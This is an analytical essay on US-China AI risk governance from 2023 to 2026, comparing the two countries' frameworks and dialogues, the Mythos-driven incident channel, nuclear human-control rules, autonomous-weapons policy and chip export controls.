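The two governments' civilian documents reveal little about shared fears over military use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security directive celebrates agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on the military's classified networks, and describes the American military as "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". China calls for restraint in military AI in its diplomatic papers, but the framework mostly advises civilian developers and users. It discusses weapons mainly as something a terrorist might learn to build.

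The two governments have nearly opposite concerns about political content. Chinese regulators fear that AI will spread material the Communist Party considers destabilizing, and most of China's binding AI rules stem from that fear. The Trump administration fears that companies or governments will build political views into AI. Its plan recommends removing references to misinformation from NIST's framework and having the federal government buy models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". A Chinese developer that trains a model to follow the party line on Taiwan could satisfy its own regulator, but CAISI would count the model's answers on Taiwan as a defect.

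Both governments mention jobs, but China's second framework is more pessimistic, predicting "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The American plan assumes that AI will mostly help workers and calls for the Labor Department to study its effects. Neither document calls on developers to protect jobs.

### What systematic comparisons have found

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this overlap more carefully in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents they collected in April 2024. The documents include laws, standards, company reports and two proposals for a Chinese AI law. The researchers excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

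They read the documents in the original languages and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which gave them 430 quotations. They then graded the overlap on each subject:

- **Strong:** most or all of the material agrees.
- **Moderate:** the two sides partly agree, with important differences.
- **Weak:** most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

Two of the eight risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency for users, received the top grade for agreement. Five received a moderate grade, including bias, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control. Only privacy received a weak grade. The two countries agreed less on how to govern AI than on its risks.

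The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities covers several risks, and the overlap varied among them. It was fairly strong on chemical and biological weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. Both sides also wanted to prevent the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Persuasion was much more of an American concern. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models copying themselves or evading oversight, but far more in the United States. The official Chinese texts of 2025 and 2026 have moved considerably on that last point.

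The United States and China both required some AI developers to report to the government, but for different purposes. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the requirement depended mainly on how much computing power a developer had used to train a model, which officials treated as a sign of dangerous abilities. In China, it depended on whether a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A popular chatbot trained with little computing power might therefore have had to register in China but not in the United States.

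#### Problems with the sample

The grades are judgments, and other readers might have graded some subjects differently. Two of the researchers graded each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed at first.

The two sides' sources also differed greatly. Executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations (about 85%), and Biden's order was especially prominent. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations (about 48%). On some subjects, the study therefore compares an American president's views with those of Alibaba or Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues reasonably argue that company papers show how firms apply Chinese rules, but a company may also copy an American laboratory's concerns even if the Chinese government does not share them.

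Much of the American evidence no longer represents federal policy because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The researchers acknowledge this and expect more continuity in standards and national security than in the details of enforcement. Their categories also leave out military use, jobs and political stability, so the study cannot show how far the two governments agree on those.

#### Other studies

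Siddiqui and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Giardini and Fritz (2024), that also found partial agreement. According to the study, the two countries had common ground on discrimination by algorithms and on cybersecurity, but the United States tended to prohibit particular uses of AI, while China preferred to license systems.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects public statements about the most serious dangers of AI, many of them from experts rather than governments. Its section on joint statements includes both the Bletchley Declaration and texts from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are unofficial meetings of scientists. In one of these texts, Chinese and Western scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Neither government has endorsed a warning this strong. Mixing the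 two kinds of source makes the governments look closer to each other, and more alarmed, than their own documents suggest.

Nobody seems to have repeated the method of Siddiqui and colleagues on documents from 2025 and 2026. A new version would probably show more overlap on catastrophic misuse, because the Chinese framework now covers it in detail, and less on bias, which the Trump administration defines differently than the Biden administration did. It might well show that the Chinese texts are more explicit about loss of control.

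### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for stopping attackers. On the cover of the third framework, *anquan* appears in both the title and the committee's name. The official English version has "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a notice about the first edition, has "safety" in the headline and "security" in the sentence below it.

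This can mislead a reader who knows only one of the languages. If a Chinese company announces that its chatbot has passed an *anquan* assessment, an American who reads "safety assessment" may imagine testers trying to extract a recipe for a nerve agent, when the testers may have spent most of their time on politically sensitive questions. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a government-linked Chinese institute that tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused instead on how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet.

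American terms have changed too. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration avoids the word "safety", and CAISI's change of name is an example. The center still tests for biological and cyber risks, so counting uses of the word would exaggerate the change in American policy. The official English version of the Chinese framework keeps "safety" in its title.

The Chinese term for "loss of control" has two meanings. In the second framework, it also appears in the name of the weapons risk, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. There it means that governments lose control over information because terrorists get hold of it, which American officials would call misuse. The Tsinghua glossary says that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control in AI, and it places both meanings under the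 same heading.

Translation can also make advice sound like law. The glossary's English version of one passage says developers "will be required" to test regularly for potential loss of control. The Chinese original says that developers carry out such tests, and contains no word for "required".

Experts from the two countries have been working on such problems since well before the governments' current dialogue. According to Brookings, the Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could understand exactly what the other meant. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged 20 terms and gave their own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They did not try to agree on one definition for each term, which is sensible because two officials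 can act on a warning if each knows what the other means by an "incident", even when their definitions differ.

### Advice, promises and law

Comparisons can also mistake advice for law. A standards committee issued the second and third editions of the framework, and Sheehan and Singer stress that the second is not binding, comparing it to NIST's voluntary framework. But China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the third edition to "the Chinese government", and an earlier China Daily article says an appendix to the second "mandates" ultimate human control.

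They also expect China to turn its advice into rules faster. Four months after the first edition, the committee published a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and within a year some standards on labeling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and developers, which would suggest that its warnings are not only diplomatic. Part of their evidence is that the committee released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later.

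However, a risk named in a warning may be left out of the eventual rules. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in early 2024 the same committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard for generative AI, then removed the reference from a later draft. The labeling standards moved quickly because they served the existing priority of controlling information, an advantage that rules on catastrophic risk lack.

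Chinese law has changed less than the frameworks. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a new clause on AI, but it created no new binding obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China. The committee's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, also advisory, explain how to classify incidents and grade their severity. Experts were still circulating drafts of a general AI law in October 2026, Concordia AI reports. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that, for now, the regulator keeps its influence by updating the framework every year.

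AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul summit's voluntary safety commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also describes more serious work at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that published a detailed process for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the US government reviews frontier models and gets priority access to them. The framework may be the most important American document on frontier risk, but it was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as it stays confidential, the public and Chinese officials can only guess whether federal reviewers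 test for loss of control as carefully as the Chinese framework recommends, or at all.

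## What made agreement possible

The United States and China faced much the same dangers from 2024 to 2026, but they reached agreements unevenly. In November 2023 they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and promised each other talks, and in November 2024 they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025 they let the UN create its panel on AI but made no joint announcement about AI risk. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. An explanation of these agreements should also account for the lack of one in 2025.

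### Dangers that cross borders

Each country faces dangers it cannot remove alone. Neither gains from an accidental nuclear war or from criminals armed with AI. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, quotes Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute, who calls cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in unofficial talks between the two countries, similarly says those talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other.

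The two countries may not feel equally exposed. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview published as the Beijing summit began, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists, because the terrorists they have in mind are domestic. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, disagrees, describing the Communist Party as preoccupied with worst cases. He thinks it worried less about AI and biological weapons because of its assumptions about how much AI adds to existing capabilities, and that those assumptions may be changing.

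Shared risk explains fairly well which subjects the two governments agreed on. They agreed on nuclear launch, catastrophic misuse and warnings of incidents, where a mistake in either country could harm the other. They did not agree on surveillance or censorship.

Shared danger does not explain the timing well, since the same dangers existed in 2025. The AI passages published in September also omit Bessent's protocol on keeping powerful models away from terrorists, which shared danger would suggest as one of the first things for the two governments to put in writing. The protocol is missing even though, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes, it moved attention away from the two countries' own military rivalry.

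### Agreements that asked for little

Skeptics think the governments agreed because the texts contained no commitment that either meant to refuse. Gewirtz's account of the Biden years, from inside the American government, gives this view some support. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the American side the "cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It changed its approach after realizing that other countries expected the two leading powers to act, and that there was "little downside" in doing so.

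Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, disagrees that the Lima sentence was easy to obtain. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so accepting it would reveal a difference between China and a close partner. Sullivan has an interest in presenting his own achievement as difficult, but China's refusal of nuclear talks and of the Seoul text in 2024 supports his account. The two accounts are compatible if accepting the sentence had a diplomatic downside for China but no military one.

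The September 2026 agreement also required few concessions, but for a different reason. Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that export controls on chips stayed out of the talks. Washington therefore did not have to relax any of those controls in exchange for the alert system.

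Both governments intend to keep developing AI, and a line for reporting accidents also did not require either to slow its developers down. According to *Scoop*, an Axios report by Curi and Caputo (2026), the Trump administration had rejected industry calls to pace AI development before the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry had warned against "fear-mongering".

Some Chinese commentators expected an agreement that would demand little. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July the columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology. The outcome was close to that, although a working incident channel would be more useful than "toothless" implies.

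Texts that require little are easy to accept, which helps explain why these contain so few duties, but it does not explain their timing. Governments must also want an agreement. The two presidents could have repeated the Lima sentence in 2025 without changing any policy, but did not. Both governments also declined the voluntary text on military AI at A Coruña in February 2026.

### What officials said about Mythos

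In April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It could also rapidly link flaws into a working attack, according to reports summarized in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers and selected outsiders. It refused Beijing access, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting*.

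Many journalists and analysts credit Mythos with reviving the official talks. The public statements of serving officials support this less directly than the headlines suggest:

- **Unnamed American officials.** They told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions on an emergency channel, which the newspaper describes as "prompted by shared alarm" over Mythos in both capitals. The one senior official it quotes directly said only that the White House wanted a channel like those it has with China on other sensitive subjects.
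- **Scott Bessent.** The treasury secretary spoke on Fox Business of "a step change in the power of one large language model", as Fudan University notes. He told CNBC that Google and OpenAI would make similar gains and that his department was helping the 11 largest American banks to fix their software, Lawder reported. But he attributed the talks with China to the American lead in AI.
- **Former American officials.** Gewirtz said the administration's change of mind "appears directly tied" to Mythos. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that its lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". Both were judging from outside the government.
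- **Chinese officials.** The foreign ministry's statement on the Beijing agreement named no model. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reports that officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon.

Chinese opinion varied. Some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy had told Sheehan that officials thought Mythos was just another cyber problem, while others had told him that officials seemed "pretty shook". A prominent Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos in a 13 May essay as evidence that managing AI risk had become a global issue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

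It is also unclear which side first asked for talks. Sheehan had the impression that the Americans were pushing the subject. But according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, a source briefed on China's outreach said Beijing had suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. China may have had more reason to talk once American companies had a powerful hacking tool that Chinese banks could not test.

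The sequence of events fits the Mythos explanation, and cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had drawn attention to, became a main subject of preparations for the September talks. Anthropic revealed the model in April, and on the 24th of that month a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the summit agenda, according to Geopolitechs. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China. In early September, a source told Reuters that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety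 Talks* (2026).

Mythos is probably why the Trump administration took up a subject it had previously dismissed. It cannot explain the agreements of 2023 and 2024, which came before it. Trump's visit to China, which was already planned, also contributed in 2026 because the two governments needed subjects for the meeting.

### Summits and trade truces

Presidents who meet in public want something to announce. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the White House, said in the Brookings discussion that Trump and Xi had created an expectation of progress by announcing AI talks in May. They already knew they would meet again in September.

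The deadline set by Xi's visit seems to have helped. When Stanciuc wrote on 21 September, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the alert system. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met. By 26 September both governments had published the agreement. Officials might have settled such a simple text within a week anyway, but the visit gave them a reason to do so.

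The AI negotiators came from trade diplomacy. A senior American official told Curi and Caputo that it made sense for Bessent to handle AI because he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China". Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) also credits the trade teams' regular contact. CBS News reports that at the Washington summit, the governments announced the incident channel alongside further work by their new Board of Trade, which had begun operating that week.

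Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce in their trade war. According to Fudan University, the two sides named AI as a promising area for cooperation. However, they did not restart the Geneva talks or make a new statement about AI risk, even though nearly everything the diplomatic explanation requires was in place.

Biden and Xi reached the earlier agreements without a tariff truce, while most of the tariffs from Trump's first term remained in place and the United States was tightening its chip controls. The truce of 2025 and 2026 mattered mainly because it kept officials meeting.

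Chen Xia offered a more cynical version of the diplomatic explanation in July, according to Asia Times. He argued that Trump wanted a show of diplomacy before the congressional elections in early November, and that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious afterwards. Events since the elections partly support him. The Commerce Department tightened access to chips on 16 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders had a friendly meeting three days later but left the chip dispute unresolved. But Trump continued to discuss AI risk after the vote, and in Shenzhen he spoke more favorably about guardrails than he had in September.

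### The American lead

According to Lawder, Bessent said in May that the United States could hold the talks because it was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. On this view, China agreed to talk because it was behind. Bessent also planned to put "U.S. values" into the resulting practices and "roll those out to the world".

Chinese commentators interpret the American motive in almost the opposite way. Geopolitechs reports that some think the United States has historically sought negotiations when its technological lead was small and relied on pressure when its lead was overwhelming. According to Asia Times, state media and other commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China formed with 28 countries in July 2026. Those partnerships cannot explain the original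 decision to hold talks, which Trump and Xi had already made in May.

The best American and Chinese models were close by some measures that spring. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the leading American model was 2.7% ahead in March, according to figures cited by Fudan University. The US government's testing center put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the leading American models, Geopolitechs reports. Bessent could therefore say that the United States led, and Chinese commentators could call the lead small, without either being wrong.

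Neither account fits the earlier record well. The United States also led in 2025, when it showed little interest in discussing AI risk. DeepSeek impressed American developers early that year with a cheap, capable model, but the Trump administration responded by stressing competition. In 2023 the American lead was larger, yet Biden sought talks. The size of the lead does not seem to determine whether Washington wants to negotiate.

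America's small lead in AI changed what the two governments had to discuss. Geopolitechs describes two American incentives. If Washington reviewed models before release and Beijing did not, Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. If the United States restricted access to models like Mythos and China did not, terrorists could get similar abilities from a Chinese model. Both problems are more urgent when the lead is only a matter of months, and they give Washington a reason to talk to Beijing even if it does not see its position as weak.

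The same difference in strength limits what China will accept. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* argues that Beijing may see proposed limits as a covert way to contain it. It compares this with China's nuclear policy, in which China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. That may be one reason the agreements so far create contacts and principles but do not cap either country's AI.

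### From expert meetings to official wording

Experts and former officials from the two countries discussed military AI for years before their governments did. Participants in these Track 2 dialogues meet without government authority, so either government can disown what they say. Edelman considers this useful because participants can explore where policies might overlap, and officials can then adopt or reject their ideas.

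The longest-running example is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. It grew out of a conversation at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, as participants recall in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), and the first meeting took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said the organizers feared an arms race between two countries that hardly communicated about AI. They hoped the two countries could work out rules that others would later adopt, as had happened with norms against the spread of nuclear weapons. By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds, according to Xiao and colleagues.

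The best evidence that Track 2 influenced an official text is the wording of the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. In early 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported a common understanding among the experts that humans must keep control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The Lima sentence, which came several months later, is closer to that wording than to the broader Western commitment of 2022.

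The similarity does not prove that negotiators borrowed the sentence. Colin Kahl, who led the American experts, said in the 2025 Brookings discussion that they were proud the presidents had "endorsed this principle", but he did not claim that they had written it. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so the experts could also have gotten the idea from the American government. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and attributed the result to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024. The dates are consistent with his account, but he did not say how negotiators had used the glossary.

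Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but says there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. In his essay, he does not credit the experts with the Lima sentence. They may have helped more modestly by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese specialists could accept the principle.

The evidence for the incident channel is weaker. Xiao Qian, who helped found the Tsinghua side of the dialogue, recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents in an article published on 12 May 2026. Two days earlier, an American official had told reporters that the White House wanted a channel. Xiao and the White House may both have drawn on years of similar proposals, and no public document links the September wording to any of them.

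Only timing and similar language suggest that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the scientists' meetings mentioned earlier, influenced governments. At the first meeting, held in England in October 2023 shortly before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western researchers called for coordinated action on the dangers of advanced AI. Days later, governments at the summit warned of catastrophic harm, but their negotiators had probably agreed on most of the declaration by the time the scientists met. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines", including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. China's 2025 safety framework also warns of systems that copy themselves. Its drafters could have taken the idea from the scientists, from foreign laboratories or from their own research.

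A lack of unofficial (Track 2) meetings cannot explain the gap in official agreements in 2025, because those meetings continued. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes a meeting of experts and former officials in Beijing from 28 to 31 October. Experts were available to advise both governments that week, but when Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, they made no statement on AI risk.

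### Why agreement stopped in 2025

The table compares the possible causes across the four periods. Its entry for 2023 covers both the Bletchley summit, where Britain brought the two governments together, and the Woodside meeting two weeks later.

| | November 2023 | November 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undemanding text possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
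| New alarm about AI | Yes, after ChatGPT | No single event | DeepSeek, mostly about competition | Mythos |
| Meeting of the presidents | Woodside | Lima | Busan | Washington |
| Truce in a tariff war | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Track 2 talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House wanted to discuss AI risk with China | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement on AI risk | Bletchley text and promise of talks | Nuclear sentence | None between the two | Dialogue and channel |

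American interest in the subject is the only factor that rose and fell with the agreements. Biden's officials pressed for talks from 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the Woodside summit that the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command. In 2025 Vice President Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety, which Gewirtz told ChinaTalk made a dialogue a "non-starter". By May 2026 the same administration was asking for a communication channel.

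Agreement required more than American interest. Biden's team got less than it wanted from the Geneva talks. Hass called that meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. The two governments reached agreement when the United States made a request, Beijing could accept the text, and both leaders wanted a result by a particular date.

China's interest is harder to trace because its officials say less in public about what they want. It may have grown for reasons unrelated to Washington. Singer points to more Chinese investment in AI safety since 2024, such as the work at Shanghai AI Lab. This investment could have made Chinese officials better prepared for the 2026 talks, but it does not explain why talks stopped in 2025, when the work was already under way.

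Four periods are too few to separate the causes with confidence. A new US administration took office between the second and third periods, so any other change it brought could also have ended the talks. Mythos and the Beijing summit came only weeks apart, so it is hard to tell whether either would have been enough alone. If a worried White House asked for an agreement at a summit and failed to get one, that would help show how much depends on the Chinese government.

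The agreements are fragile because they depend on the White House. Chinese analysts told Geopolitechs that Congress or a later change in American politics could undo whatever China accepts. Recently, for example, the second round of the Geneva talks never took place after Trump returned to office.

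## Whether the agreements have changed what either government does

The agreements have led American and Chinese officials to talk about AI, but they have probably changed little else. Neither government has publicly attributed a change in a weapon, a military order or an AI program to any of the agreements. Since the Lima meeting, the United States has put a policy on human control of nuclear weapons into law, mostly for domestic reasons. It has also begun to set up a command for autonomous warfare and has tightened its chip restrictions on China. China has published much less about what it has done.

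### Nuclear forces

Five weeks after the Lima statement, on 23 December 2024, Biden signed the annual defense policy act, which sets a US policy on the same subject, AI in nuclear forces, in Section 1638. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also should not compromise how the weapons function or the checks that confirm an order is authentic.

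A positive action is presumably one that a person must take before a launch can happen. Suppose a computer prepares a launch and fires after two minutes unless an officer cancels it. This system would probably violate the policy in Section 1638, because the officer can stop the launch but does nothing to start it. The Lima sentence is less clear about such a case. However, Section 1638 only states a policy and sets no penalty, and Congress endorsed careful use of AI in early warning networks.

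Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) pointed out that Biden and Xi had agreed on the same policy in Lima. The law followed the summit, but members of both parties had already sought a ban on AI launch decisions in 2023. Encode, an advocacy group, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped the armed services committees of both chambers develop the section. The Lima agreement may have made the policy easier to defend, but Congress would probably have adopted it anyway.

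In June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which had prohibited handing nuclear decisions to AI. It is unclear whether its replacement, NSPM-11, keeps that prohibition. Section 1638 remains in force either way, because a president cannot repeal a law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would set a firmer rule, forbidding the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would still allow AI to help choose targets, because the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting as well. Congress had not settled the final text by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper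 and Burke, 2026) compared the version passed by the House with the committee's.

China does not appear to have published a comparable law, regulation or doctrine since Lima. Its promise required no new rules, so this is not evidence that China has broken it. But outsiders can follow the American side of the Lima statement through bills and memoranda, and they have little more than the statement itself for the Chinese side.

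### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning either.

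Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. No public report seems to confirm that the Pentagon has issued the new version.

Other American decisions in 2026 favored faster adoption. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, Liang reports. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. According to the White House, the memorandum also requires approval before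 anyone disables or modifies an AI system that troops depend on. That strengthens the military's control over its software, but a developer who discovered a dangerous fault might have to wait for permission to fix it.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after the White House published the agreement on the AI dialogue. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component. On 30 November, eleven days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare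 Command*.

Congress supports the expansion but wants more rules. The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control. The military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets, and a central repository would track failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House version defers more to the Pentagon. Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease about the administration's policies, not to any agreement with China.

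The military also shows signs of concern about advanced AI. According to LawAI, the 2026 defense act required a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The Bletchley Declaration encouraged this kind of work, but Congress ordered it without needing an agreement with China.

China is also building autonomous forces. Its military calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and ground robots through Beijing. China is not known to have published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell which strikes a Chinese officer has to approve.

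Only the broadest version of the understanding that Bessent reported after Shenzhen, which covers "any" military decision, would clearly change these programs. Both armed forces almost certainly comply already with the narrowest version, which covers launching a "major military operation", and the American directive requires more than that version does. A new command for drones would also be compatible with the narrowest version, since officers would still order the campaigns. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The rewritten directive would be an obvious place for Washington to do so.

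### The chip rule and the supply-chain declaration

A Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad from advanced American chips that they were not allowed to buy. The rule also requires exporters to obtain new licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect at once, but companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain the licenses.

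The department was open about its purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes officials as saying the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the reported remarks, neither ministry identified the sentence it believed the United States had broken.

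The texts on AI risk contain no such sentence. The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima statement and the September passages on the dialogue do not mention chips. The ministries may have been thinking of the trade truce, or of "constructive strategic stability", a phrase from the Beijing summit in May.

China would have a better argument if it cited the phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" in the 2024 UN resolutions, as its ambassador did when objecting to American investment rules. A rule that treats customers differently based on where their companies are headquartered is hard to call non-discriminatory. But the resolutions are not binding.

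Chip policy has also changed independently of the agreements. The Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) eased the licensing policy for some advanced chips in January 2026. Bessent said in November that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license but had ordered few, AsiaOne reports. Washington thus loosened one control and tightened another within a year, and neither step required the two governments to change what they had said about AI risk.

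The immediate background to the November rule was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish to preserve good relations with China may have postponed a chip control, a larger effect on American conduct than any visible effect of the AI texts. But the delay would have protected the whole relationship, including the trade truce, and it ended three days before a summit.

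On 15 November, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the materials, chips and infrastructure that AI depends on. The signatories agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

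According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the ten signatories plan five working groups and want to prevent illicit transfers of sensitive technology, but they took on no binding duties. The partnership did not protect its members from American controls. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day the Commerce Department listed it among the countries with a high risk of diversion.

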